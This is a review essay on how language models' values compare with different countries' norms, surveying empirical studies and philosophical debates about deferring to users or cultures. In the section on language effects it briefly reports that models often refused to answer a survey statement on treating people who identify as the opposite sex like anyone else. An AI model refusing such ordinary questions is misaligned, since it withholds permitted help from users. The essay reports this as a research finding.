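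The Mexican result is consistent with the reward models having learned other people's preferences, but the pattern across countries is less clear. Tülu 3 did better for Chile than for New Zealand, and OpenAssistant did best for South Africa. The samples are also very small. Oh and colleagues tested on 15% of each country's participants, so a country with 25 participants would contribute about four. They excluded the United States and Britain as majority populations, which leaves no familiar group for comparison. All the conversations were in English. Some errors must also reflect the inconsistency that Ghafouri and colleagues found in PRISM's ratings.

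Further training on each country's own comparisons raised OpenAssistant's average accuracy to 62.1% and its accuracy for Mexico to 60.9%. Tülu 3 barely improved, reaching 62.9% on average and 52.2% for Mexico. Some of OpenAssistant's gain may have come from training on PRISM's kind of conversation, which comparisons from any country could have provided. Training it on Canadian comparisons and testing it on Mexican ones would help separate this effect from that of learning Mexican preferences.

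## How far are current models from the norms of the people they serve?

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) tested finished models rather than reward models. The researchers put ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to a series of GPT models, which had grown to five by 2024. They placed the answers on a map of 107 countries and territories, using Zhang and colleagues' two value dimensions. The models landed closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. GPT-4o, for instance, was 0.20 units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. The researchers then told the models to answer as an average person born and living in a given country. This moved the three newest models closer to the real national average for 71 to 81% of countries. GPT-4o's distance from Jordan fell to 0.36, but its distance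 from Finland, which it had matched closely by default, rose to 2.43.

### Claude's survey answers and its advice

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) asked whether a model trained on written principles has a similar lean, and whether that lean carries over into its advice. The study used 55 World Values Survey questions on which countries differ widely, covering sexual morality, gender, religion, tolerance of neighbours, politics and economics. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025, answered each question five times in survey form. Its answers correlated most strongly with Germany's national averages (r = 0.86), followed by those of the Netherlands and New Zealand, and most weakly with Libya's (r = 0.28). The United States ranked 14th (r = 0.77). These correlations show whether Claude's scores rise and fall across the questions as a country's do, but not how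 far apart the scores are.

Pourdavood reports that Claude's position lay outside the range of all 90 countries' averages on 31 of the 47 questions with enough valid answers. Claude rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Pourdavood describes such positions as ones "that no human population holds". But this compares one respondent with averages, and any person who answers 10 also falls outside the range. A yes-or-no question asked whether people would object to drug addicts as neighbours. Claude gave the tolerant answer, scored as 2, and the most tolerant country averaged 1.64, so 64% of people there answered as Claude did. On the broader self-expression dimension, Claude scored 1.88 and Denmark 1.87. Claude's answers therefore look like those of a consistently liberal northern European. On 40 of the 47 questions, Claude gave the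 same answer all five times.

People seldom ask an assistant to rate homosexuality out of 10, so Pourdavood also rewrote each question as a request for advice. In one, a parent from a traditional family asks what to do after a 19-year-old son says he is gay. Claude answered each request once without a location and once for each of 12 countries, which were named in an opening sentence such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". A separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4 then read the advice and estimated where it fell on the original survey scale.

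Naming a country barely changed those positions. The average shift ranged from −0.17 standard deviations for Bangladesh to 0.09 for France, smaller in size than the 0.2 that researchers conventionally call a small effect. Opposite shifts can cancel out in an average, but the score did not change at all in 407 of 545 comparisons. Of the other 138 scores, 83 moved towards the named country's real average and 55 moved away. This is weak evidence of adaptation, because an answer near the end of a scale has more room to move towards most countries' averages than away from them, so random changes would also tend to bring it closer.

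Pourdavood concludes that stating a country changes the rhetoric of Claude's responses but not their substance. The study supports the claim about substance better than the one about rhetoric. Claude presented several views but leaned towards one in 61% of all responses, gave a clear recommendation in 30%, weighed the views evenly in 5%, and explicitly deferred to the user's culture or values in only 3.5%. These proportions were much the same for Egypt and Nigeria as for Sweden and Germany, but varied far more by subject. On gender and family, 80% of responses gave a clear recommendation and none deferred, while on moral questions such as abortion and euthanasia, 13% gave a clear recommendation and 8.5% deferred.

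The scoring may have missed some differences in substance. The coder looked only for the implied view of homosexuality, so if Claude had warned the parent in Egypt about the son's legal risks there, the advice would have been more useful but could have received the same score. The coder was also a Claude model, so it might share Claude's blind spots. A human coder checked 40 of the 715 responses and agreed closely with the model, but Pourdavood notes that both share a Western perspective. The cue was also minimal. A user who mentions Egypt has not asked for Egyptian advice or said that she shares the majority's views, so it isn't obvious that Claude should have changed its position.

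The result is also limited to divisive questions, and Claude may be much closer to everyone on matters where countries agree. The model tested is several generations old. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 gave nearly the same survey answers (r = 0.96), but Pourdavood did not test its advice. The study does not establish that the constitution caused the lean, because it could not separate the constitution's effect from that of the training text or human ratings. The GPT models that Tao and colleagues tested leaned the same way without Claude's constitution.

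National averages also don't perfectly represent the people who use an assistant. *Implicit bias in digital health*, a study of attitudes to public health, found that models represented internet users and people with more education and income more faithfully than others. Everyone who uses an online assistant is an internet user, so Claude may be closer to the norms of its actual users in Libya than to those of Libyans in general. The gap between Claude and its users could grow as older and poorer people start using these products.

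### Knowing what other societies accept

A model with liberal defaults could still adapt when a user asks, if it knew what people in Egypt or Japan expect. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for this knowledge. The study used a survey in which about 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated how appropriate 150 scenarios were. Each scenario combined one of 15 everyday behaviours, such as arguing, laughing or flirting, with one of 10 situations, such as a party or a restaurant. The models estimated the average rating that people in a named society would give, from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), rather than giving their own opinions.

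All four models made societies look too similar. The spread of their estimates across societies was only 43 to 49% of the spread in the survey. They also did poorly at identifying which societies were stricter about a given behaviour. The correlation across societies between a model's estimates and the survey averages, calculated for each scenario and then averaged, was between 0.23 and 0.33, depending on the model. Random error in the survey and the models' answers explains little of this, since correcting for it raised the range only to 0.26–0.40.

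Within a single society, the same models did well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across the scenarios. The two results are compatible because some differences between situations hold almost everywhere. People in most countries find laughing more acceptable at a party than at a funeral, so a model using only such general rules could rank many scenarios correctly for any country but would miss where Japan departs from the general pattern. A model can therefore score well on a country's norms and still miss the differences that matter to an unfamiliar population.

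Accuracy across societies depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's correlation was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. For arguing, the behaviour closest to the Japanese worker's problem with his boss, it was 0.16. The models did better on behaviours that survey participants tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in such behaviours, which would give models more to learn from, but they caution that 15 behaviours are too few to confirm this.

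The models also made smaller errors for more developed societies. Most of this advantage disappeared once the researchers accounted for these societies having less unusual norms and ratings that varied more between scenarios. The development gap is therefore weaker evidence that the models lack knowledge about poor countries than it first appears.

When the researchers named no society, three of the models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude's were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The models' default ratings matched real American manners less closely. The actual American survey results ranked between 4th and 24th out of 90 in closeness to those ratings.

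Every model also underestimated how acceptable behaviour was, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. Advice based on these estimates will sometimes be more cautious than people's neighbours would require.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark. Its participants were volunteers, on average 70% of them students, with a mean age of 28. But students' averages were almost identical to those of the full samples, and asking GPT-5 specifically about students hardly improved its estimates. The format may be a bigger limitation, because the models had to reply with only a number. Eriksson and colleagues acknowledge that the models may know more about a society than this method reveals. For example, a model that gives a poor estimate for arguing in Japan might still explain well, in prose, how a subordinate there raises an objection.

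### What changes with the language

Users in different countries often write in different languages, so a model might adapt to them even if they never say where they live. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, a study from July 2026, looked for such differences in 309,815 real conversations in which users had given Claude a subjective task. The company sampled equally from three models and the 20 most common languages on its site. Claude labelled each response for the presence of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy. The researchers then grouped values that tended to occur together into four axes:

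- Deference or caution: accommodating what the user wants, or guarding against risk and harm.
- Warmth or rigour: expressing care and encouragement, or stressing accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candour or execution: admitting uncertainty, or delivering a polished and confident result.

People ask for different things in different languages, so the researchers adjusted for the task, the topic and the values that users themselves expressed. After this adjustment, Claude leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, with more politeness, humour and praise for the user's ideas. It leaned most towards rigour in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English, but languages differed less on deference versus caution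 than on warmth versus rigour.

These tendencies are modest. The four axes together capture only 15% of the variation in the values that Claude expresses. For comparison, the largest average lean that Anthropic reports for any of the three models is Opus 4.7's lean toward caution, at 0.24 standard deviations. Anthropic describes the differences between models as small compared with those between conversations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a lean of 0.24 would put about 59% of a model's conversations on the cautious side of the overall average, instead of the 50% expected with no lean. If the shifts between languages are of a similar size, a user would have trouble noticing them in a single conversation.

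Small shifts in tone can still affect substance. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and the other in Russian, and come away with different impressions of its quality. The company says it isn't yet sure how much of this variation is desirable. Claude may be following each language's conversational norms, or its training may have worked less well in some languages than in others. Anthropic did not ask users what they would prefer.

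Several studies have found that changing the language of a prompt changes models' judgments as well as their tone. Li, Kang and De Bie (2025), in *Human-AI Moral Judgment Congruence on Real-World Scenarios*, gave five models 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Translating a post into another language changed the models' verdicts. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found similar inconsistencies after translating two sets of moral problems into five languages. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of attitudes to mental health, found that models judged a friend's depression to be more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, when given the same information in English instead of Chinese. A bilingual user could therefore get different advice about the same friend depending on which language she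 used.

Such changes don't necessarily bring a model closer to the people who speak the language. *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 actions were, in the languages of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. It asked each question ten times per language and compared the average answers with public opinion. The answers differed between languages but matched public opinion best in English-speaking and Western European countries.

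The pattern also depended on the subject:

- On bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging, the model was stricter than the public almost everywhere.
- On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, its answers varied much less between countries than people's did and clustered around the range typical of Western countries. Vicario and colleagues are inconsistent about whether this made the model stricter or more permissive than people elsewhere.
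- On political violence, the model's answers varied more between countries than public opinion did, and they were generally more permissive.

GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so these results are only weak evidence of the exact positions of current models. The magazine The Argument also found that models tend to express liberal and secular values in languages whose typical speakers don't share them. Models often refused to respond to the survey statement that people who dress or identify as the opposite sex should be treated like anyone else. When they did respond, they typically agreed strongly, while only 12% of people in the World Values Survey do.

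The effect of language can also vary by question. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) tested more than 30 openly available models on opinion questions in eight European languages. It used professional survey translations, because a poor machine translation can change the question and therefore the answer. It also varied the order of the options and other details that should not matter. Only seven models were consistent enough for the full set of 24 questions. These models gave much the same answer in every language to some questions and clearly language-specific answers to others. A company therefore can't assume that the effect of language it measures on one subject applies to every other subject.

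### Why language can shift an answer when a stated country does not

Pourdavood's users wrote in English and mentioned a country in one sentence. A language model generates each word based on all the text before it. In those conversations, the rest of that text, including Claude's English answer so far, resembled English-language advice. In an Arabic conversation, every word makes the model more likely to follow patterns it learned from Arabic text, including how writers address strangers, offer praise and discuss family, even if the user never mentions Egypt.

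The training that gives the assistant its default may add to the difference, because it may work less well in languages with less data. Anthropic suggests this as one possible reason for the shifts it found, along with differences in the kinds of text available in each language, but it has not established the cause. If the training explanation is right, the assistant follows its default less closely in Hindi than in English, wherever the user lives.

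Naming a country in an instruction can change a model's answers substantially. Tao and colleagues told models to answer as a resident of Jordan, which changes the task from giving advice to predicting what a Jordanian would say. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Bulté and Rigouts Terryn, 2025) compared such instructions with changes of language, using 63 survey questions, 11 languages and 10 models. Telling a model to take a country's cultural perspective brought its answers closer to that country's than using the country's language did. Doing both worked no better than giving the instruction in English. Even then, the models' answers stayed closest to those of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

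The contrast between language and country is therefore narrower than it first seems. The language of a request can change a model's answer more than a passing mention of the user's country, but less than an instruction to take a country's perspective. Even the comparison between language and a passing mention rests on separate studies. Pourdavood scored moral positions in invented requests to an older model, while Anthropic measured broader tendencies in real conversations with newer ones. A direct test would give one model the same requests for advice in Arabic and in English, with and without a mention of Egypt.

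A model's estimates can also vary more between languages without becoming much more accurate. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The spread of Claude Opus 4.6's estimates across societies doubled, from 41% of the real spread to 82%, but their average correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. The other three models' correlations rose somewhat more, by 0.10 to 0.12.

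Language is a crude guide to a population's norms. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire in that survey, and none of the four models recovered the differences between them in either Arabic or English. Vicario and colleagues' method gave Mexico, Argentina and Chile identical scores because the answers for all three were in Spanish. Many people use English at work without sharing American or British norms. In Nigeria, 55% of the World Values Survey questionnaires were in English, so a model that adapted only to language would treat many Nigerians like British or American users.

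## What are the reasons for deferring, and where do they stop?

A gap between a model's answers and a population's norms does not by itself mean that anyone ought to close it. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that studying what people do or believe cannot alone establish what an AI system ought to do, since people may be mistaken. The annotators who shaped the model's default answers may be mistaken too. A case for deferring therefore needs moral premises, and some of the usual ones favour the individual user while others favour the user's group.

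### Respecting the user's choices

The argument from autonomy is that adults are entitled to make the decisions that mainly affect their own lives, and that an assistant takes away a little of that control when it imposes its developer's idea of a good decision. If both claims are true, the assistant should follow the user's wishes in such matters.

The office worker in Japan has to live with his boss's reaction, so he should decide how bluntly to speak. This is a reason to defer to him rather than to his colleagues, and to write the direct draft if he is tired of hinting. Autonomy also favours an accurate answer about the disputed historical event, because a user can't make up his own mind about his government from a false account. The parent who wants to stop a wedding is trying to control someone else's decision, so autonomy mostly favours the daughter.

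Deferring to a group rather than an individual requires a further premise. *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (Okin, 1998) summarises and then criticises one from the political philosopher Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka argues that culture gives people options to choose from and makes those options meaningful, so weakening a culture also weakens its members' ability to choose. He adds that, with some exceptions, a group that wants special protection must leave its members free to question and reject its customs. On this view, an assistant has a reason to help a user follow a custom, but no reason to help others force it on her.

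### Knowing what works locally

How well a way of correcting a boss works depends on how the boss and the rest of the office react. People who work there can predict those reactions better than annotators in another country, so the assistant should follow local judgment about what will work. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a related argument against building one AI system to maximise everyone's combined preferences, citing economists who held that no central planner could gather and process all the information such a task requires. A company that sets one standard of good manners for a hundred countries has a smaller version of this problem.

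But an assistant that softens the worker's message because of its own estimate of Japanese manners is still relying on an outsider's judgment. The models that Eriksson and colleagues tested were poor at identifying where people find arguing more or less acceptable. The argument is therefore a reason to give more weight to what the worker says about his boss than to any assumption the assistant makes about Japan.

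Knowing how to achieve a goal also doesn't settle whether to pursue it. A parent may know which uncle could frighten the fiancé away, but that is no reason for an assistant to help arrange the visit. People who grew up under censorship may know less about disputed events than outsiders do, although a survivor may know things that no foreign writer does.

### Who gave the company a mandate?

A company that decides how an assistant discusses marriage or authority in a hundred countries has some power over how people there live. Those people did not elect the company or agree to its principles. If power over a society requires its people's authorisation, the company should defer to that society's norms.

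Gabriel grounds this argument in John Rawls's view that reasonable people will continue to disagree about how to live. Even a developer who had found the true morality could not convince everyone else with evidence and reasoning, so building it into a powerful technology would impose it on people who reject it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of a "tyranny of creator values".

A company could reply that nobody has to use its product, and that newspapers choose an editorial line without holding an election. Coyne partly agrees. He thinks developers have property rights, and perhaps a speech interest, in how their models talk. In his view these count most in matters of style, while politically divisive questions call for public input. The reply is also weaker when people can't easily avoid the assistant, for instance because their school or employer has built its systems on it.

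The argument's last step is weaker, because the company's lack of a mandate does not imply that somebody else has one. The daughter never authorised her community to choose her husband. Gabriel likewise denies that a government is entitled to decide what AI does in a country merely because it rules there. The lack of a mandate is a good reason for an assistant not to lecture the parent about mixed marriages, but a much poorer reason to press the community's view on the daughter.

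### Making everyone more alike

Another worry is that a few models with similar leanings advise people all over the world. If people act on the advice, their habits will converge, and they will lose ways of life that matter to them. Assistants should therefore give different answers in different places.

Zhang and colleagues found that models from different companies cluster in the same corner of the value map. This supports the claim that models have similar leanings, but it doesn't show that users change. A worker whose blunt memo goes badly will probably not write another, so influence seems more likely where nobody gets quick feedback, such as on a teenager's idea of what a marriage should be like. Researchers would also find influence hardest to measure there.

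Localised answers could cause the same loss on a smaller scale. If everyone in Japan receives the standard Japanese answer, the assistant makes Japan look more uniform than it is and may help make it more uniform. Kymlicka distinguishes between a culture surviving and its character at one moment being preserved. A culture can survive while many of its members change their minds about marriage, so preserving variety does not require an assistant to repeat older customs.

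### The anthropologists' dispute of 1947

People were asking whether respect for cultures has a limit long before AI. The anthropologist Melville Herskovits wrote the American Anthropological Association's *Statement on Human Rights* (1947) in response to a United Nations commission's work on what became the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It appeared under the name of the association's Executive Board, but the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) describes it as written in a personal capacity.

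Herskovits advanced three propositions:

1. Individuals develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultural differences.
2. Science has discovered no technique for judging the quality of cultures.
3. Standards and values are relative to the culture they come from, so a declaration based on one culture's moral code will apply less well to humanity as a whole.

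He believed any worldwide standard had to start from the idea that "man is free only when he lives as his society defines freedom". Much of the world was still under colonial rule, and he argued that Europeans and Americans had used their confidence in their own values to justify exploiting other peoples.

Julian Steward of Columbia University replied in a comment in the American Anthropological Association's *AAA Statement on Human Rights and Steward's Response* (1947). He doubted that anthropologists meant to approve of caste in India or the "racial caste system" of the United States, though both were part of their societies' values. Nazi Germany was the hardest case. Herskovits had written that where a state oppresses its people or conquers others, "underlying cultural values" might restrain it. Steward called this "the fatal breach in the dyke", because anyone who appeals to some of a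 culture's values against others has already judged which are better.

Herskovits's second proposition also supports less than he needed. If nobody can show that one culture's values are better than another's, it doesn't follow that everyone must respect them all. A society that prized conquest could use the same proposition to deflect criticism, and Herskovits plainly wanted to criticise empires. His historical argument is better. Powerful outsiders who were sure they knew how other people should live did enormous damage. That gives anyone with comparable reach, including an AI company, a reason for caution that doesn't depend on relativism.

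His defenders can also answer Steward's point about the breach. Most cultures contain values that their own members use to argue for reform, and an outsider may do better to appeal to those values than to import a doctrine. But his defenders can't easily defend his conclusion, because if the daughter is free only when she lives as her community defines freedom, then by definition the community cannot make her less free by choosing her husband.

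The American Anthropological Association changed its position in 1999, when its members adopted the *Declaration on Anthropology and Human Rights*. The 2020 statement describes the declaration as taking a "radically different stance". The newer texts commit anthropologists to defending human rights and to protesting when others use human difference as a basis for violence. Some of Herskovits's concern remains, since the 2020 statement also opposes any jurisdiction imposing its own interpretation of these rights on another.

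### Norms and the people who bear their cost

Okin objects to deference because members of a group do not have equal power. Men, often older men, usually have the most say in stating what the custom is. Many customs concern marriage, divorce, children and inheritance, where the burden falls mainly on women and girls. Outsiders who defer to the stated custom therefore tend to strengthen the people already in charge.

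In her 2001 talk *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, Okin cites Laurie Olsen's study of immigrant students at a Californian high school. The young men tended to feel that they could choose between two cultures, while the young women felt that they had to find a way between them, because their families expected them to carry on the original culture through their marriages and children. Okin also describes a Muslim woman in India whose husband, a successful lawyer, divorced her after 40 years and left her without an income. The Supreme Court ordered him to support her. After protests from within the Muslim community, to which the woman also belonged, the government passed a law in 1986 to overturn the judgment.

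The political theorist Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, agreed with Okin about forced marriage and other cruelty, but thought she judged less extreme cases too readily. He argued that treating a woman as indoctrinated because she accepts her community's view of her role is patronising and denies her the equality that feminists want for her. He described Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear a headscarf, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show boys at school how they wished to be treated. He would demand respect for basic rights "but go no further", because a community that outsiders constantly harass is likely to unite against them. The cultural theorist Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, added that Okin made minority cultures look "monolithic" and overlooked their own traditions of reform.

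In her reply, *Susan Okin Responds*, Okin recommended consulting young women separately from the group's leaders. She accepted that the young women would disagree, some seeing the headscarf as a statement of identity and others as an imposition. She thought older women might defend a restrictive custom partly because they had gained their own standing by observing it.

An assistant talking to the parent cannot consult the daughter, but it can avoid treating the parent's account as the view of the whole community. Bhabha's point suggests that where some clergy of the same faith accept mixed marriages, the assistant can mention them. The parent then hears an argument from inside the tradition rather than an outsider's judgment of it.

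Okin and Parekh both reject forced marriage, so neither would let an assistant help the parent confiscate a passport. Kukathas accepts in *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (2001) that feminism and multiculturalism are in tension, but he has defended leaving illiberal communities largely alone. Even this much more tolerant position gives little support for helping the parent. According to Okin, he held that an immigrant community may try to live by its customs but cannot expect the wider society to enforce them against a member. He was writing about the state, and an assistant is more like a hired letter-writer, but it would still be giving outside help to the stronger party.

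### Preferences shaped by deprivation

Sometimes a person disadvantaged by a norm says she is content. Amartya Sen, in a passage that Gabriel quotes, observed that people with few opportunities "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than people who grew up in better circumstances. Martha Nussbaum has made similar arguments. If someone wants little because she has learned to expect little, satisfying her preference is weak evidence that her life is going well. Deferring to that preference may also prolong the conditions that produced it.

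Suppose the daughter, not the parent, writes to the assistant and asks for help breaking off her engagement kindly. She may value her family's faith more than this marriage, or she may have concluded that nobody will ever let her choose. A common proposal is to follow the preferences people would have if they were fully informed and reasoned well. This helps if she wrongly believes she needs her parents' legal consent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it doesn't help with genuine changes in values. If years in an oppressive setting have changed what someone cares about, their new preferences may be neither better nor worse informed than their old ones.

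Parekh's complaint about condescension is persuasive here, because circumstances shape everyone's preferences, including those of the annotators and of the philosophers who write about adaptation. An assistant that overrode the daughter's request because it suspected adaptation would be taking control from someone who may already have little. The argument gives it better reason to make sure she knows her options, and then to help with the letter she asked for.

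### Other people, and the facts

Users can accept risks for themselves but not for others. If the nurse misreads a terse answer and gives too much of a drug, the patient suffers without having agreed to the risk. A user's preference should therefore carry less weight as more of the consequences fall on other people.

This principle is harder to apply where people disagree about what counts as harm. The parent may believe that the marriage will harm other third parties by hurting the grandparents and damaging a younger sister's prospects. Gabriel warns that preferences about other people's conduct can restrict those people's freedom if a system counts them automatically. Yet Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some such preferences are part of caring about someone, as when a parent wants a child to do well. An assistant can't dismiss the parent's wish just because it concerns the daughter.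 It can distinguish persuading her with a letter from coercing her by taking her passport, which removes options that a letter leaves open. An offer to buy her a house only if she marries within the faith falls between the two, and communities will classify it differently.

An assistant has less room to defer on facts. Someone who sincerely asks what happened in 1989 wants the truth, which is the same for every audience, so a group's preference gives no reason to change the account. Local people may have evidence that the model lacks, but if that evidence is good, the developer should correct the answer for everyone. Which facts an answer includes can reasonably vary by audience, since a nurse and a patient need to know different things about the same drug.

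Coyne thinks public input should help decide whether an assistant says who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuses to answer, even though the question has a factual answer. But a vote on whether to discuss something can suppress it as effectively as a vote on what is true. In a country where most people believe the official account of a massacre, a representative panel might well choose to have the assistant refuse to discuss it.

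### Wronged, or badly predicted?

These arguments affect how we should describe a population that had no part in training. Suppose that no Indonesians rated a model's answers, and that Indonesian users find some of those answers offensive. Whether the company has wronged them depends on which job it gave its annotators. Coyne distinguishes three jobs, which he treats as separate models of annotation, and the answer is different for each.

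Coyne considers complaints about representation misplaced under the *extension* model, where annotators stand in for the designers. The company wasn't trying to predict what Indonesians think, so it hasn't mispredicted it. It also didn't wrong them by hiring people who agreed with its staff, though it remains responsible for any harm that results.

On the *evidence* model, a company that wanted to know what Indonesians consider offensive got a bad prediction because it used a bad sample. Coyne thinks a bad sample can also wrong people. A pool meant to represent a community harms the members it leaves out, in the way that exclusion from politics or art does. If the company wanted to know what actually harms people, it may also have committed an *epistemic injustice* (wronging people as sources of knowledge) by ignoring those best placed to notice certain harms.

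On the *authority* model, annotators resemble a small legislature, so the company has wronged the absent Indonesians even if it predicts their views perfectly. A government that correctly guessed every citizen's vote would still not have held an election. On the *evidence* model, a perfect prediction would remove most of the complaint.

Coyne wants developers to choose the model according to the question. Questions about medical doses require evidence about facts, while questions about offensiveness require evidence about a community's standards. He leaves the choice between an excited and a neutral tone largely to the company, but thinks a tone's cultural appropriateness depends on community standards. The Japanese worker's request is about cultural appropriateness, because he needs to know how his colleagues will take the message. If the assistant gets this wrong, it has made a poor prediction,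 whether or not he also has a grievance about who was asked.

Coyne does not resolve whom the legislature should represent, which is a problem for the authority model. A random sample of 1,000 people from around the world has about an 85% chance of including nobody from Estonia. Coyne notes that minorities may deserve more influence than their numbers give them. Separate national panels would help Estonians, but a panel that faithfully represented the daughter's community could still vote against her.

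### Fair principles

Three broader positions address what an assistant should follow instead of its developer's values or a raw count of preferences. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept, each for their own reasons. Rawls called this an "overlapping consensus". Gabriel thinks human rights are a promising candidate because Islamic, Confucian, African and Western traditions all offer justifications for them. He also considers voting and public deliberation.

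Human rights offer a plausible minimum standard. The right to protection from violence and bodily interference is enough to rule out helping the parent threaten the fiancé. But Gabriel acknowledges that the most widely accepted rights mainly forbid things and leave many decisions open, including how the worker should correct his boss. Even where people agree on a principle, they may disagree about what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on principles such as fairness but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant. The review also found few contributions from Africa or from South and Central America.

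There is especially little consensus on marriage. The Universal Declaration gives adults the right to marry without any limitation due to religion. But Okin notes that several countries, including India, Israel and Jordan, entered reservations to the later convention on women's rights, mostly to its article on equal rights in marriage and divorce. She found no comparable cultural or religious reservations to the convention on racial discrimination.

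Gabriel's other approach is Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Someone who might turn out to be either the parent or the daughter would probably permit a frank letter and forbid stealing a passport. A devout parent could object that someone who has forgotten her faith cannot judge what it is worth.

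*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) allows fair principles to vary somewhat with local customs, provided that they come out of a fair process of social deliberation.

### Fitting the setting

Leibo and colleagues focus instead on context in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). People behave differently with friends, with family and at the office, and they judge AI systems by the setting too. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for one that handles customer complaints. On this view, a developer should ask what is appropriate in a particular context and doesn't need one set of values for every use.

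This works well for the worker and the nurse, since an office and a hospital ward each have recognisable standards. It is less helpful when the setting itself is the problem. The parent's relatives may consider financial pressure on the daughter appropriate, but their acceptance does not show that it is right. The daughter and her fiancé may also belong to a second setting with different standards, such as a university or a workplace, and someone applying the theory would still have to decide which setting's standards to use.

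### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning an AI system with the standards of its social role. For a general-purpose assistant, that means the ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this without describing it that way. An annotator who marks an answer as "helpful" is usually judging it against a standard rather than reporting what she wants for herself. Her choices are then data about the standard, and the company need not treat them as the goal.

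They suggest that an ideal assistant would not presume to know what someone wants, or assume that a preference in one context carries over to another. It would help people make hard choices without pretending to know which option is best. It would respect a user's underlying values, which may matter more than the immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. It would also respect other people, so if an angry user wanted to hurt someone, it might refuse to help or try to dissuade them.

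For the parent, this would mean that the assistant takes the religious concern seriously, helps the parent express it, and declines to help with threats. It also explains why an assistant that understands the family's norms does not have to behave like a member of the family.

People have different ideas of a good assistant. In one office a good secretary tells the boss about a mistake at once, and in another she protects him from embarrassment. People who disagree about norms can therefore also disagree about what the role requires. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that society must settle these standards, and propose that everyone affected negotiate them. That would be slow, and powerful groups could dominate the talks. But it could give women in the daughter's position a say in what assistants will do for parents, which they can't have once the parent's conversation has begun.

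## What should a model do when a user may differ from the group?

Suppose the office worker in Japan tells the assistant that he prefers plain speaking. His preference conflicts with his colleagues' expectations, and the assistant has to decide how much weight to give each. Borah and colleagues built a test of such conflicts, called PACT, from two existing collections of cultural norms. Each of its 318,720 items describes a situation, an "actor" who must decide what to do, and a "receiver" whose country determines which norm applies. In one, the actor wants to start eating while the food is hot, but guests in India often wait for the host. GPT-4o invented the preferences, and human annotators approved 96% of the sample they checked. The model under test says whether the actor should follow the custom or the preference, and neither choice counts as correct.

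### Which models side with the custom?

The full test covered GPT-5.4-mini and five small open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Llama was the most permissive, choosing the preference in 34% of items from one collection and 45% from the other. Mistral chose it in less than 1% of items from each. DeepSeek chose it in 24% of items from the first collection but 2% from the second, while OLMo chose it in 3% from the first and 21% from the second. A model can therefore look flexible or strict depending on which customs the test includes.

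Larger open models from the same families were also strict. They allowed the actor to drop the custom 2% of the time when only the actor wanted to, 9% when only the receiver did, and only 26% even when both did.

The researchers also compared open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Llama moved strongly towards personal preferences and Qwen moved slightly the same way, while DeepSeek and especially Mistral moved towards the custom. Borah and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness may favour the individual, while training for respect and appropriateness may favour the custom. This is a guess, because they had only the developers' brief public descriptions of the training. Developers can't assume that instruction tuning makes a model more deferential to users.

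The country in an item shifted the models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender. Models allowed preferences to override custom more often in Western and Latin American settings than in Asian and Middle Eastern ones. Llama was most permissive about Australia and Brazil, while Bangladesh and Saudi Arabia were among the countries where it was strictest. Part of this difference may come from the mix of subjects in the items, which varies by country. A norm about religious dress, for example, is harder to set aside than one about tipping.

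### People disagree most about their own country

Borah and colleagues then asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States about 63 of the situations, and collected 4,098 judgments. Participants said what they would personally do and what most people would consider appropriate. Agreement, measured as the share of people who chose the more common answer, was 80–81% when participants judged their own country and 88–91% when they judged another.

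Participants would also personally follow custom less often in their own country (66% of situations) than in a distant one (79%). The models had the opposite tendency, allowing preferences least often when the actor came from the country where the scene took place.

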